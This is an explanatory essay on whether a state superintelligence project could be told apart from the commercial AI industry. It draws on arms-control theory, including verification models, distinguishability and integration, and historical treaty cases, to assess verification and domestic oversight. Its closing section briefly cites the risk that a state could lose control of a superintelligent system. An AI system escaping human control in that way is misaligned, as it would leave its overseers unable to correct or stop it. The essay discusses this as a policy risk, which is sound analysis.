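# Could a national superintelligence project stay separate from the civilian AI economy, and what would integration mean for oversight?

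## What a national superintelligence project would be, and what would make it separate

A national superintelligence project is an effort that a state owns, funds or commands to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state may declare that aim or hide it. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known AI project of this kind. Its most capable models come from companies that sell them.

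Those companies and their data centres, chips, staff, models and customers make up the civilian AI economy. People disagree about how separate a state project could be from it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 and 2025 that a project would be separate enough that rival states could verify that none existed. Critics expect superintelligence to develop gradually from the commercial industry.

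An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training produces the weights, and for a leading model it takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it. One data centre can do both. The weights fit in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it.

In US government documents, the word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a much broader meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions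 towards objectives that people set. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found agencies mixing the two terms. For example, the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may narrow. The technology industry still uses the one-word form in the stricter sense, which is the one that matters in arguments about a national project.

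### Forms a project could take

A state could organise the work in several ways, which the table sets out from the most state control to the least.

| Form | Who owns the computers | Who employs the researchers | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | The state | The state |
| Government site run by contractors | The state | The contractor | The state |
| Consortium of companies under contract | The companies, or companies and state jointly | The companies | The state, through the contract |
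| Private companies under state direction | The companies | The companies | The companies, subject to the state's orders |
| No project | The companies | The companies | The companies |

The US government has long used contractors to run its sites, including most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. State direction of private companies is harder to classify. A government that orders companies to build superintelligence has a superintelligence project, even if it owns nothing. Rules about who may use a model, how to guard it or when to release it don't amount to such a project if the companies still decide what to build.

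The aim matters just as much where the state owns everything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes an effort under the Secretary of Energy to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and researchers in one system for AI-assisted research. The state owns the laboratories and directs the work, but the declared purpose is scientific discovery. The Genesis Mission is therefore a superintelligence project only if its real purpose is different, which an outsider cannot determine by looking at the facilities.

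### Five respects in which a project can be separate

Ownership does not settle how separate a project is from the civilian AI economy. That depends on five things:

- Sites and chips. The project is separate here if its data centres and chips do no commercial work, even if the chips come off the same production line as everyone else's.
- Staff. It is separate if its researchers work for nobody else and do not move back and forth between the project and the companies.
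- Models and methods. It is separate if it trains its own models from scratch, using techniques that the companies do not have.
- Money. It is separate if the state pays the whole cost and neither investors nor customers contribute.
- Products. It is separate if nothing it makes goes on sale.

A project can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a defence ministry pays $5 billion a year, all from the state budget, for a project whose results go only to the ministry. The ministry owns no data centre. It rents 100,000 of the 500,000 chips at a company's site, and the rest serve ordinary customers. The company lends the project 300 researchers for two years at a time, and they then return to their old jobs. They start from the weights of the company's best commercial model and train it further with the company's own methods. This project has separate money and products, but it shares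 sites and chips, staff, and models and methods with the company.

A national project can be separate from the civilian AI economy in some respects and not others, so anyone who calls one "separate" has to say in which respects. Suppose a ministry runs its project on 100,000 chips in a commercial data centre, where it looks like any other commercial site in a satellite photograph. If the ministry buys the chips and moves them to an army base, the photograph will look completely different. But the researchers will still go back to their company with what they have learned, and the model they started from will still be on sale.

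### Who has proposed or predicted one

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people use that term for AI that only matches human ability, but the Commission's definition went further to include systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which comes close to superintelligence.

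The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX Rating", a defence priority that moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue, for the things they need. In the table, this counts as work by companies under contract, and it looks little like Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb. Unless the contracts forbade it, the programme would share chips, staff and models with the commercial industry. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the Commission can only advise, and Congress has not publicly funded such a programme.

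Others accepted the idea of a large national effort but disagreed about its shape. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo moon programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society, whereas the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compared a single centralised project with several and tentatively opposed centralising because it would concentrate power. People have also used the name "Manhattan Project" for much more than actual plans. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race as a whole "Manhattan Project 2".

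*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*, is mainly a forecast. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to act late and then all at once, as they had with the atomic bomb. An advisory committee on uranium existed from 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

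His main reason was espionage. He thought a private company probably could not protect its weights from the Chinese state. Doing so would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of the data centres. He considered this security problem nearly enough by itself to require a government project. He also thought that no chief executive should command what would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, when laws, courts and an established chain of command already govern the armed forces.

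Aschenbrenner also favored a government project for safety reasons. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. Someone might then have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, while intelligence reports showed a rival catching up. He doubted that competing companies would wait. He was not confident that a government would handle the decision well either, but he thought it had better odds. Finally, he wanted a state to be in charge of defending against new weapons and preventing others from obtaining superintelligence.

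Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, or take the form of a joint venture in which the leading companies "voluntarily" merged. He did not insist on nationalisation. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The project would have separate sites and staff and largely separate funding, but it would inherit its models and methods from the companies. Its products would stay with the state at first and reach the market later. His precedent is Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

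A month later the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024). He accepted the premises about rapid progress and military importance but denied that a state takeover follows. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms produce most of it and the armed forces are just another customer. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments keep their lead by guarding the last few steps of production. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state directly oversees much of their supply chain.

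The disagreement is about whether a trained model is more like a finished weapon or like electricity, an input that is worth little until someone adds tools and secret information. Tabarrok supported the electricity view with figures from 2024, when the model GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of a set of real software problems, and 14 to 23 per cent once a company had built an agent, a program that lets the model act in steps, around it. Those figures are now out of date. In November 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, made using the company's model Claude. As models become more capable, a thief gains more from stealing their weights, and electricity offers nothing comparable to steal. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that state help with security is needed, but it does not show that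 a national project is needed, since a government could vet staff and guard data centres while leaving the companies to run them.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so as of December 2026 that window has only just opened. None of the visible signs has appeared: the leading companies have not merged, no core team has publicly moved to a secure site, and Congress has not approved the trillions of dollars it would need. A smaller project could exist in secret, but it would be very hard to hide one on the scale he described.

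Washington has not started the project that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, although several of his other predictions have come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article by Stephen Witt that credits him with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. He expected roughly these conditions to push Washington into a project. So far it has kept relying on the companies, though it has also set up a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes the US lead to "our AI industry". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), written in November for readers on the American left, the journalist Spencer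 Ackerman was still demanding that the state seize the AI companies.

According to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*, Anthropic is also one of the largest bets of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, and he thinks the company's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or $420 billion under "heavy" restrictions. That bet is compatible with a project built on contracts, but it would be odd for someone who expected the state to take the company away from its customers.

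### Two kinds of oversight

Under any of these arrangements, other states would want to know whether a project existed and how far it had got. If they had an agreement to limit such projects, they would also want to check that everyone was complying. This checking, whether by a state's own intelligence services or by agreed inspection, is called verification. At home, the legislature, courts, regulators, shareholders, staff and press would want to find out what the project was doing and be able to stop or correct it. Domestic accountability is their power to do these things.

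A project can be hidden from domestic overseers but visible to foreign governments, or the reverse. Aschenbrenner notes that even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project, while Soviet spies inside it were passing its secrets to Moscow. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AI successor. In the hypothetical case of the rented chips, by contrast, a parliamentary committee with the right to read the contract would learn most of what foreign satellites could not detect.

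## Distinguishability and integration: what makes a dual-use technology possible to inspect

States have seldom limited their arms by agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) found that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat, is incomplete. A state that means to comply could ease that fear by opening its territory to inspectors until its rivals were certain to notice any cheating. It holds back because inspections also expose information that rivals could use against it. For example, inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base.

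Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

### How much inspection an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman worked this out in a model with two states. One may try to build a new weapon, and the other watches it. In each period an attempt costs k and has a probability λ of success. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. The watching state makes concessions as long as its rival appears to comply, and withdraws them if it finds cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, its rival will not cheat in secret if:

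λG − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S

G is the cheating state's gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is the most the watching state can offer for compliance while still preferring the agreement to ending it. The left side is the temptation to cheat. The right side is the reward for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the watching state detects the attempt.

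Suppose λ is 0.2, k is 4, G is 100 and S is 40. The temptation is then 16, and the agreement holds if τ is at least 0.25. If the weapon is worth 150 instead of 100, τ has to be at least 0.56. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any.

If satellites and spies can detect cheating often enough to sustain an agreement, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, the state being watched has to open up. But openness may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war, and beyond some point that state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If detecting cheating often enough requires more openness than that, the two states cannot agree. If inspectors would learn nothing of military value, openness has no such limit, and the model allows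 an agreement however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq shows how much damage can follow when a state fears how inspections will be used. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because Iraq had hidden such programmes before, US intelligence agencies presumed that the work continued despite the lack of direct evidence, and the United States invaded in 2003.

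How much a state risks by letting inspectors in depends partly on the state and partly on the technology. Inspectors learn less new information in a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites than in one where the government controls the news and the army owns the sites.

### Two properties of a technology

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" does not help a negotiator much. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe replaced that yes-or-no label with two properties, distinguishability and integration, that vary between technologies.

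Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. The idea grew out of older work on war and peace. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more easily when they can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Volpe moved the line in a 2019 article on 3D printing and nuclear programmes, asking how well observers can separate military from civilian activity. Four attributes determine the answer:

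- Physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns, which no merchant ship has. A microbe in a weapons laboratory can be the same as one in a vaccine laboratory.
- Development pathway. Military and civilian versions may need different equipment and production methods, or they may come out of the same factory.
- Deployment pattern. Armies hide or camouflage air defence radar and place it with missile launchers. Airport radar stands alone in the open.
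- Speed of conversion. If it takes a year to turn a civilian product into a weapon, rivals have a year to notice.

When distinguishability is low, a state can disguise a violation as civilian activity, and its rivals need more information to catch it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the detection constraint. States can ease it by spying more or by agreeing to more intrusive inspections. Both options have drawbacks, and spying may still not be enough to detect cheating.

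Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It has two attributes, the range of uses and the marginal cost (the cost of each additional unit). Both come from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, which spread into more industries as they became cheaper. A technology can be important without being highly integrated. Nuclear weapons, for example, have low integration because they are expensive and have few uses, while small drones have high integration because they are cheap and have many.

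High integration makes inspection dangerous. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a factory that makes drones for farmers. They might discover a weakness that the country's unarmed military drones share. They would learn how many drones the factory could build in a war, and where to bomb or sabotage it. They might also copy the design of a power system and pass it to a competing firm. At a military base, they would see any other weapons the army keeps there. Inspectors at a nuclear power station would learn much less about the rest of a country's forces.

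The disclosure constraint is the harm a state expects from what inspectors would learn beyond the matter they are inspecting. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, because a technology can be common in one and rare in the other. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians use it for little except setting off avalanches. They assume governments care most about protecting military secrets, and almost as much about protecting commercial ones.

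### Four combinations, and the dead zone

Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations and a prediction for each.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: the best prospects. States can see violations, and inspectors would learn little else. | Detection constraint: modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can afford to accept them, usually over a narrow range of activities. |
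| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint: modest prospects. Inspections are risky, but states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. | Dead zone: the worst prospects. States need intrusive inspections and cannot afford to accept them. |

In the dead zone, giving inspectors more access would help them tell a weapon from a civilian product, but it would also expose more unrelated secrets. Restricting access to protect those secrets would make cheating easier.

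Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for them, from firearms to cyber weapons. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count twice, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they looked at what states agreed or tried to agree, what monitoring they accepted, and what negotiators said about it. Then they graded how well the history supported the theory.

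| | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **29** | **23** | **1** | **5** |

More than half the episodes involve the disclosure constraint, and most of these concern ordinary weapons such as aircraft, warships and armoured vehicles. States often limited these weapons without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the total tonnage of each power's battleships and aircraft carriers. The signatories used their intelligence services to check on one another, since a battleship would have been hard to disguise as a freighter in the shipyard. In 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries accepted inspections of tanks and combat aircraft, which are easier to hide, but they restricted when and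 where inspectors could go.

The five dead-zone episodes are cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no means of verification, and other states could not easily detect that the Soviet Union was violating it.

Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring and the grading themselves, which is a reason for caution about their count of 23 strong results out of 29, with none against. Under their codebook, the coder decides which attributes matter most in each case, so two careful people could reach different scores. Some of the grades also look generous. Vaynman and Volpe expected agreements under the detection constraint to be difficult but possible, which fits almost any outcome, and they counted both a treaty with intrusive inspections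 and a failed negotiation as strong support. Motor vehicles also count as strong support for the dead zone, although the listed outcome is only that no agreements exist. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles have the same outcome but count as neutral, because other factors made arms control unattractive.

Three of the other neutral cases are limits that the victors of a war imposed on the losers, who could not refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Germany, for example, had to admit inspectors to its factories after 1918. The inspectors still struggled to tell whether factories were making weapons, because many machines could make either weapons or civilian goods, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work.

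The theory also leaves out everything else that affects arms control, such as the balance of power and domestic politics. Vaynman has since written about domestic politics in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. A technology's position in the table therefore indicates which obstacles negotiators will face, not whether they will succeed. The histories of particular technologies are better evidence for this than the totals, especially where negotiations changed along with the technology.

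### Rockets and anti-satellite weapons

In the 1950s and 1960s the same types of rocket launched satellites and carried nuclear warheads. The first satellite, Sputnik, went up in 1957 on a modified R-7, a Soviet intercontinental missile. The first American astronauts in orbit rode converted Atlas missiles. US intelligence knew by 1962 where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the military programme used the same boosters and launch sites, so finding a site did not reveal what it was for.

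In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. To verify it, both sides would declare their factories for missiles and space rockets, give notice of every launch, and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union refused. Rockets had few uses at the time and integration was low, so in theory inspections carried only a low risk of disclosure, but some risk remained. The Americans had doubts too. One internal US paper warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, might reveal sensitive information about US warheads.

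By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had come to differ in design and operation. Space rockets became larger, still used liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers increasingly used solid fuel and put missiles in hardened underground silos and, later, on mobile launchers. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers limited their missiles in the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I and SALT II. Later treaties included missile inspections, but inspectors did not need to visit space rockets.

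Another explanation is that satellites got better at monitoring. Coe and Vaynman use the failed freeze and SALT I to argue that the superpowers could agree once they were able to monitor each other without help. Vaynman and Volpe instead emphasize the rockets themselves, and point out that the 1971 estimate relied on differences in design and launch facilities. The two explanations are hard to separate because the differences between a silo and a launch pad only help an observer who can see them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in their online appendix that improving satellites made the differences more visible. They also warn that the differences could fade again. China and Iran have launched space rockets from mobile launchers, and Iran has tested a solid-fuel satellite launcher.

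Space technology went in the opposite direction. Early satellites each did one job, which their orbits and radio signals usually revealed. Spy satellites, for example, tended to fly over the poles so that the Earth's rotation would bring new territory into view on each pass. U.S. officials trusted their own intelligence enough to sign the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provision for verifying that ban.

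During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so almost any advanced spacecraft was a potential anti-satellite weapon. Integration rose in the same years, as armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting and businesses used them for shipping, surveying and communications.

The superpowers tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but could not work out how to let the Soviet Union verify that. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that verification was impossible because so many other systems could attack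 satellites, and that the inspections that might help could expose secret US space systems and harm civilian ones.

Bad relations between the superpowers, which some historians blame for these failures, probably do not fully explain them. Relations worsened sharply when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but the anti-satellite talks had already stalled by then. The strongest evidence for the theory comes from comparing those talks with the missile talks. In June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles that each could easily recognise. In the late 1980s they again agreed on elaborate inspections for missiles and on nothing for anti-satellite weapons. Politics and mistrust were the same in both sets of talks, so the difference must lie in the weapons or in how much each side wanted to limit them.

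### Nuclear material and chemical weapons

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, but the same enrichment plant can keep enriching it until it is fit for a bomb. A country can also extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, either to run special reactors or to make weapons. The civilian and military processes diverge only at the end, when someone shapes the material into a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from an ostensibly civilian programme.

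Distinguishability is therefore very low. Yet nearly every country has accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept the right to enrich uranium, a dual-use activity, provided that inspectors could check what they did with it. In 1967, a US official explained that inspections were needed because other countries could often find a nuclear plant without help but could not tell what went on inside it.

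States could accept these inspections because nuclear technology is separate from other technology. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw an advantage in inspection, because Moscow would have less reason to attack West Germany's nuclear industry if it could see that nobody was building a bomb there. Later agreements gave inspectors more access but kept them within the nuclear programme. The 2015 agreement with Iran had one of the most intrusive inspection systems ever devised, but Iran refused to discuss limits on anything outside its nuclear programme.

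Politics also helped bring about the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they pressed some of them to join. The isolation of nuclear technology helps explain why states that wanted an agreement, or felt obliged to accept one, could live with the inspections.

The chemical industry is closely integrated with the rest of the economy. It supplies almost every other industry and sells products worth $3–4 trillion a year. Chemical weapons are also hard to recognise. Sarin, a deadly nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, and a plant that makes ordinary products can often switch to poisons quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, still provides for intrusive inspections, and nearly every country has joined, even though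 the size of the civilian industry should make such inspections very hard to accept.

Several things made chemical weapons inspections possible. Only specialised military units handled the weapons, so inspections threatened few other military secrets. Governments already inspected domestic chemical plants for safety and pollution, and the companies were used to it. The industry was also old, and by the 1990s it had few secrets that would help a competitor. Companies still worried about the secrets they had, and they helped write the rules. Under a procedure known as managed access, inspectors may enter any site, but the host can first lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment.

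Biotechnology has had the same scores as chemistry since 1953: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. Biotechnology companies were young and competed through research, and they opposed inspections that might expose that research. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place chemistry under the detection constraint and biotechnology in the dead zone.

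The theory is weak when military and civilian integration differ, because the scores then do not determine which cell a technology belongs in. Vaynman and Volpe classified such technologies by studying which concern dominated the negotiations that the theory is supposed to explain. The comparison is still useful because it identifies something the scores leave out. A large civilian industry can tolerate inspection if its methods are mature and already open to regulators. Inspection does far more harm to a company whose value lies in research its competitors have not yet seen.

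### What the theory implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe concluded that AI would end up in the dead zone. They expected military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. They also expected AI to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so a state that opened one system to inspection might expose many others. They thought these obstacles would remain even after the present uncertainty about AI's effects had passed.

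They suggested that states agree on how they may use AI instead of what they may possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states go on making them. Other countries can see a gas attack without inspecting a factory, but they can respond only after the attack. That may be tolerable for a weapon that does limited damage, but it is a poor safeguard against one whose first use could be decisive.

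The data give this forecast less support than the table of results might suggest. The data set includes only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems and means of production. It therefore leaves out information technology itself, and "cyber" covers only tools for breaking into computer systems or disrupting them. Nothing in the data resembles a general-purpose AI model, which can both write software for a bank and help design a missile.

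In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe briefly scored some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors, high-performance computers and electricity. They rated all three as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same scores they expect for AI. No treaty limits any of these technologies, so adding such cases to the dead zone would have let them claim even stronger results. They rightly left them out because states had little to gain from such limits and never seriously considered them. The lack of a treaty on electricity is therefore no evidence that inspectors could not have enforced one. Because these cases are excluded, the forecast for AI is an inference from how states have dealt with weapons, not from past attempts to control a technology like AI.

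The result can also depend on how broadly the technology is defined. Armed forces use chemicals everywhere, in fuel, explosives and plastics, but Vaynman and Volpe score their military integration as low because they count only the poisons that specialised units handle. Similarly, they exclude production equipment as a separate category but consider it where it serves one particular weapon, as enrichment plants do. AI as a whole may well belong in the dead zone, but a narrower category, such as an attempt to build superintelligence, would need its own scores.

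## The argument that a superintelligence project would stand apart from civilian AI

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) scored superintelligence separately from AI in general. They agreed that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems are nearly identical and both will be everywhere. But they thought a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That would move it from the dead zone to the permissive zone, where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to have the best prospects.

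The claim takes up only a few paragraphs of a paper that mostly argues against the United States racing China to superintelligence. Separateness matters to the argument because two states have less reason to race if each can see that the other is not racing.

### The steps of the argument

Katzke and Futerman reason roughly as follows:

1. A treaty should leave most AI alone and cover only attempts to build superintelligence.
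2. With present methods, such an attempt would need the very largest data centres, full of chips that observers can identify as AI chips. Together these signs should set it apart from civilian AI development.
3. Until an attempt succeeds, nobody is using superintelligence, so it is not integrated into the economy.
4. A state can keep the chips that train superintelligence away from the chips that run AI for its armed forces. Inspectors at the training site would then learn little about the armed forces.
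5. Avoiding a race is worth so much that states would put up with some leaks anyway.

Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to do much of the checking without inspectors. Rivals can already use satellites to see a huge data centre being built, so using it as evidence gives away no new secrets. Rivals could also monitor energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Katzke and Futerman's *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) repeats the argument more briefly for general readers.

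In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Katzke and Futerman accept that control could become harder if developers learn to train superintelligence across many separate sites or find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Either change would weaken the main physical sign they rely on, because the project would no longer need one enormous site.

They also write that verification has succeeded under precisely these conditions, but the historical evidence is more limited than that suggests. Only two of Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes fall in the permissive zone, and the intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical plants developed outside it.

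### Superintelligence or military AI?

Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to refer to the difference between military and civilian uses, while Katzke and Futerman use it to refer to the difference between superintelligence and lesser AI.

A treaty could reasonably forbid superintelligence no matter who builds it. A company that trained one to design medicines would break the rule just as an army would. Inspectors would still need to tell what the treaty forbids from what it allows, but they would not have to work out what the builder intended, which is the hard part at a uranium enrichment plant.

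Inspectors would have to judge a model's capability, which comes in degrees. A battleship is a different kind of ship from a freighter, but a superintelligent model might differ from a permitted one only in being better at the same tasks. Its developers might not know how good it was until they had trained and tested it. A treaty would therefore need a limit on something inspectors could measure earlier, such as the amount of computation in a training run. Because that limit would be a proxy for superintelligence, it could turn out too high or too low.

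Moving the line also means scoring the technology again on the four attributes that Vaynman and Volpe used. Katzke and Futerman's evidence mostly concerns one of these, physical characteristics: big sites and recognisable chips. That evidence distinguishes a superintelligence project from a hospital's diagnostic software. To distinguish it from a company's project to train its next commercial model, they would also have to show that the company uses smaller sites or different methods, or that converting its data centre would take long enough for rivals to notice.

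This is harder because they recommend aiming a treaty at "projects developing frontier general purpose systems". Frontier models are among the most capable in existence at a given time, and as of December 2026 companies sell them to the public. A treaty that covered them would regulate some of the most valuable products in the civilian AI economy. Limiting the treaty to superintelligence would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to distinguish superintelligence from those products.

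Vaynman and Volpe took a different approach in a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They still placed AI in the dead zone, but they advised governments to stop thinking of it as a stand-alone "superweapon" and to treat it as something that changes other weapons, as the internal combustion engine did. They thought governments could make military and civilian AI distinguishable where the two look the same, for example by requiring military systems to use distinct hardware. Leading states and companies would set such standards together in what Vaynman and Volpe called an "AI cartel".

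Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect the project to be recognisable by its size, without any such rules. The cartel's marking of military systems would help a rival count armed drones, but it would not reveal that a company was close to superintelligence, because the company's model would carry no military mark.

### Integration before there is a product

No technology is integrated into the economy before it exists, whether it is superintelligence or a cyber weapon that nobody has written yet. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless put cyber weapons in the dead zone. To check that nobody is writing one, inspectors would have to search computers that hold many other secrets.

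Integration matters in their theory because it indicates what inspectors would learn about other equipment that uses similar technology or is in the same place.

Keeping training chips and military chips in separate buildings deals only with the problem of shared locations. An inspector who examines a training run to find out whether it will produce superintelligence may still see the developer's methods, and perhaps the weights of a model that the company sells and the army has adapted.

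If both states kept the agreement, neither would have a superintelligence project to inspect, so inspectors would visit the largest commercial data centres to check that none had become one. What they could learn there depends on how those data centres are used today, and it would not help them that superintelligence has no customers yet.

In their 2025 article, Katzke and Futerman write that restricting superintelligence would not disrupt existing civilian or military systems, because neither economy relies on it. This is a good reason to think a ban would be easy to obey, at least if it did not also cover ordinary frontier models. Inspecting for compliance could still take considerable resources.

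The best defence of this argument is that inspectors may hardly be needed. If superintelligence projects are as easy to recognise from outside as the battleships of the 1920s were, high integration would make an agreement harder without ruling it out. If they are not, states would need inspectors at the sites where inspectors could learn the most. The argument therefore depends on its claim about distinguishability, but much of it could survive if its claim about integration is wrong.

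### Why imperfect verification might be enough

An observer who could usually recognise a superintelligence project would still miss some. Katzke and Futerman regard a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so they think states could accept imperfect detection.

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, disputes this description and traces it to the familiar argument that if we do not build it, they will. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

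Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from what supporters of a race believe, which they accept for the sake of argument. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous even for the winner. A rival that saw the project coming might attack it, or the state might lose control of the system. If the state kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the country's own institutions.

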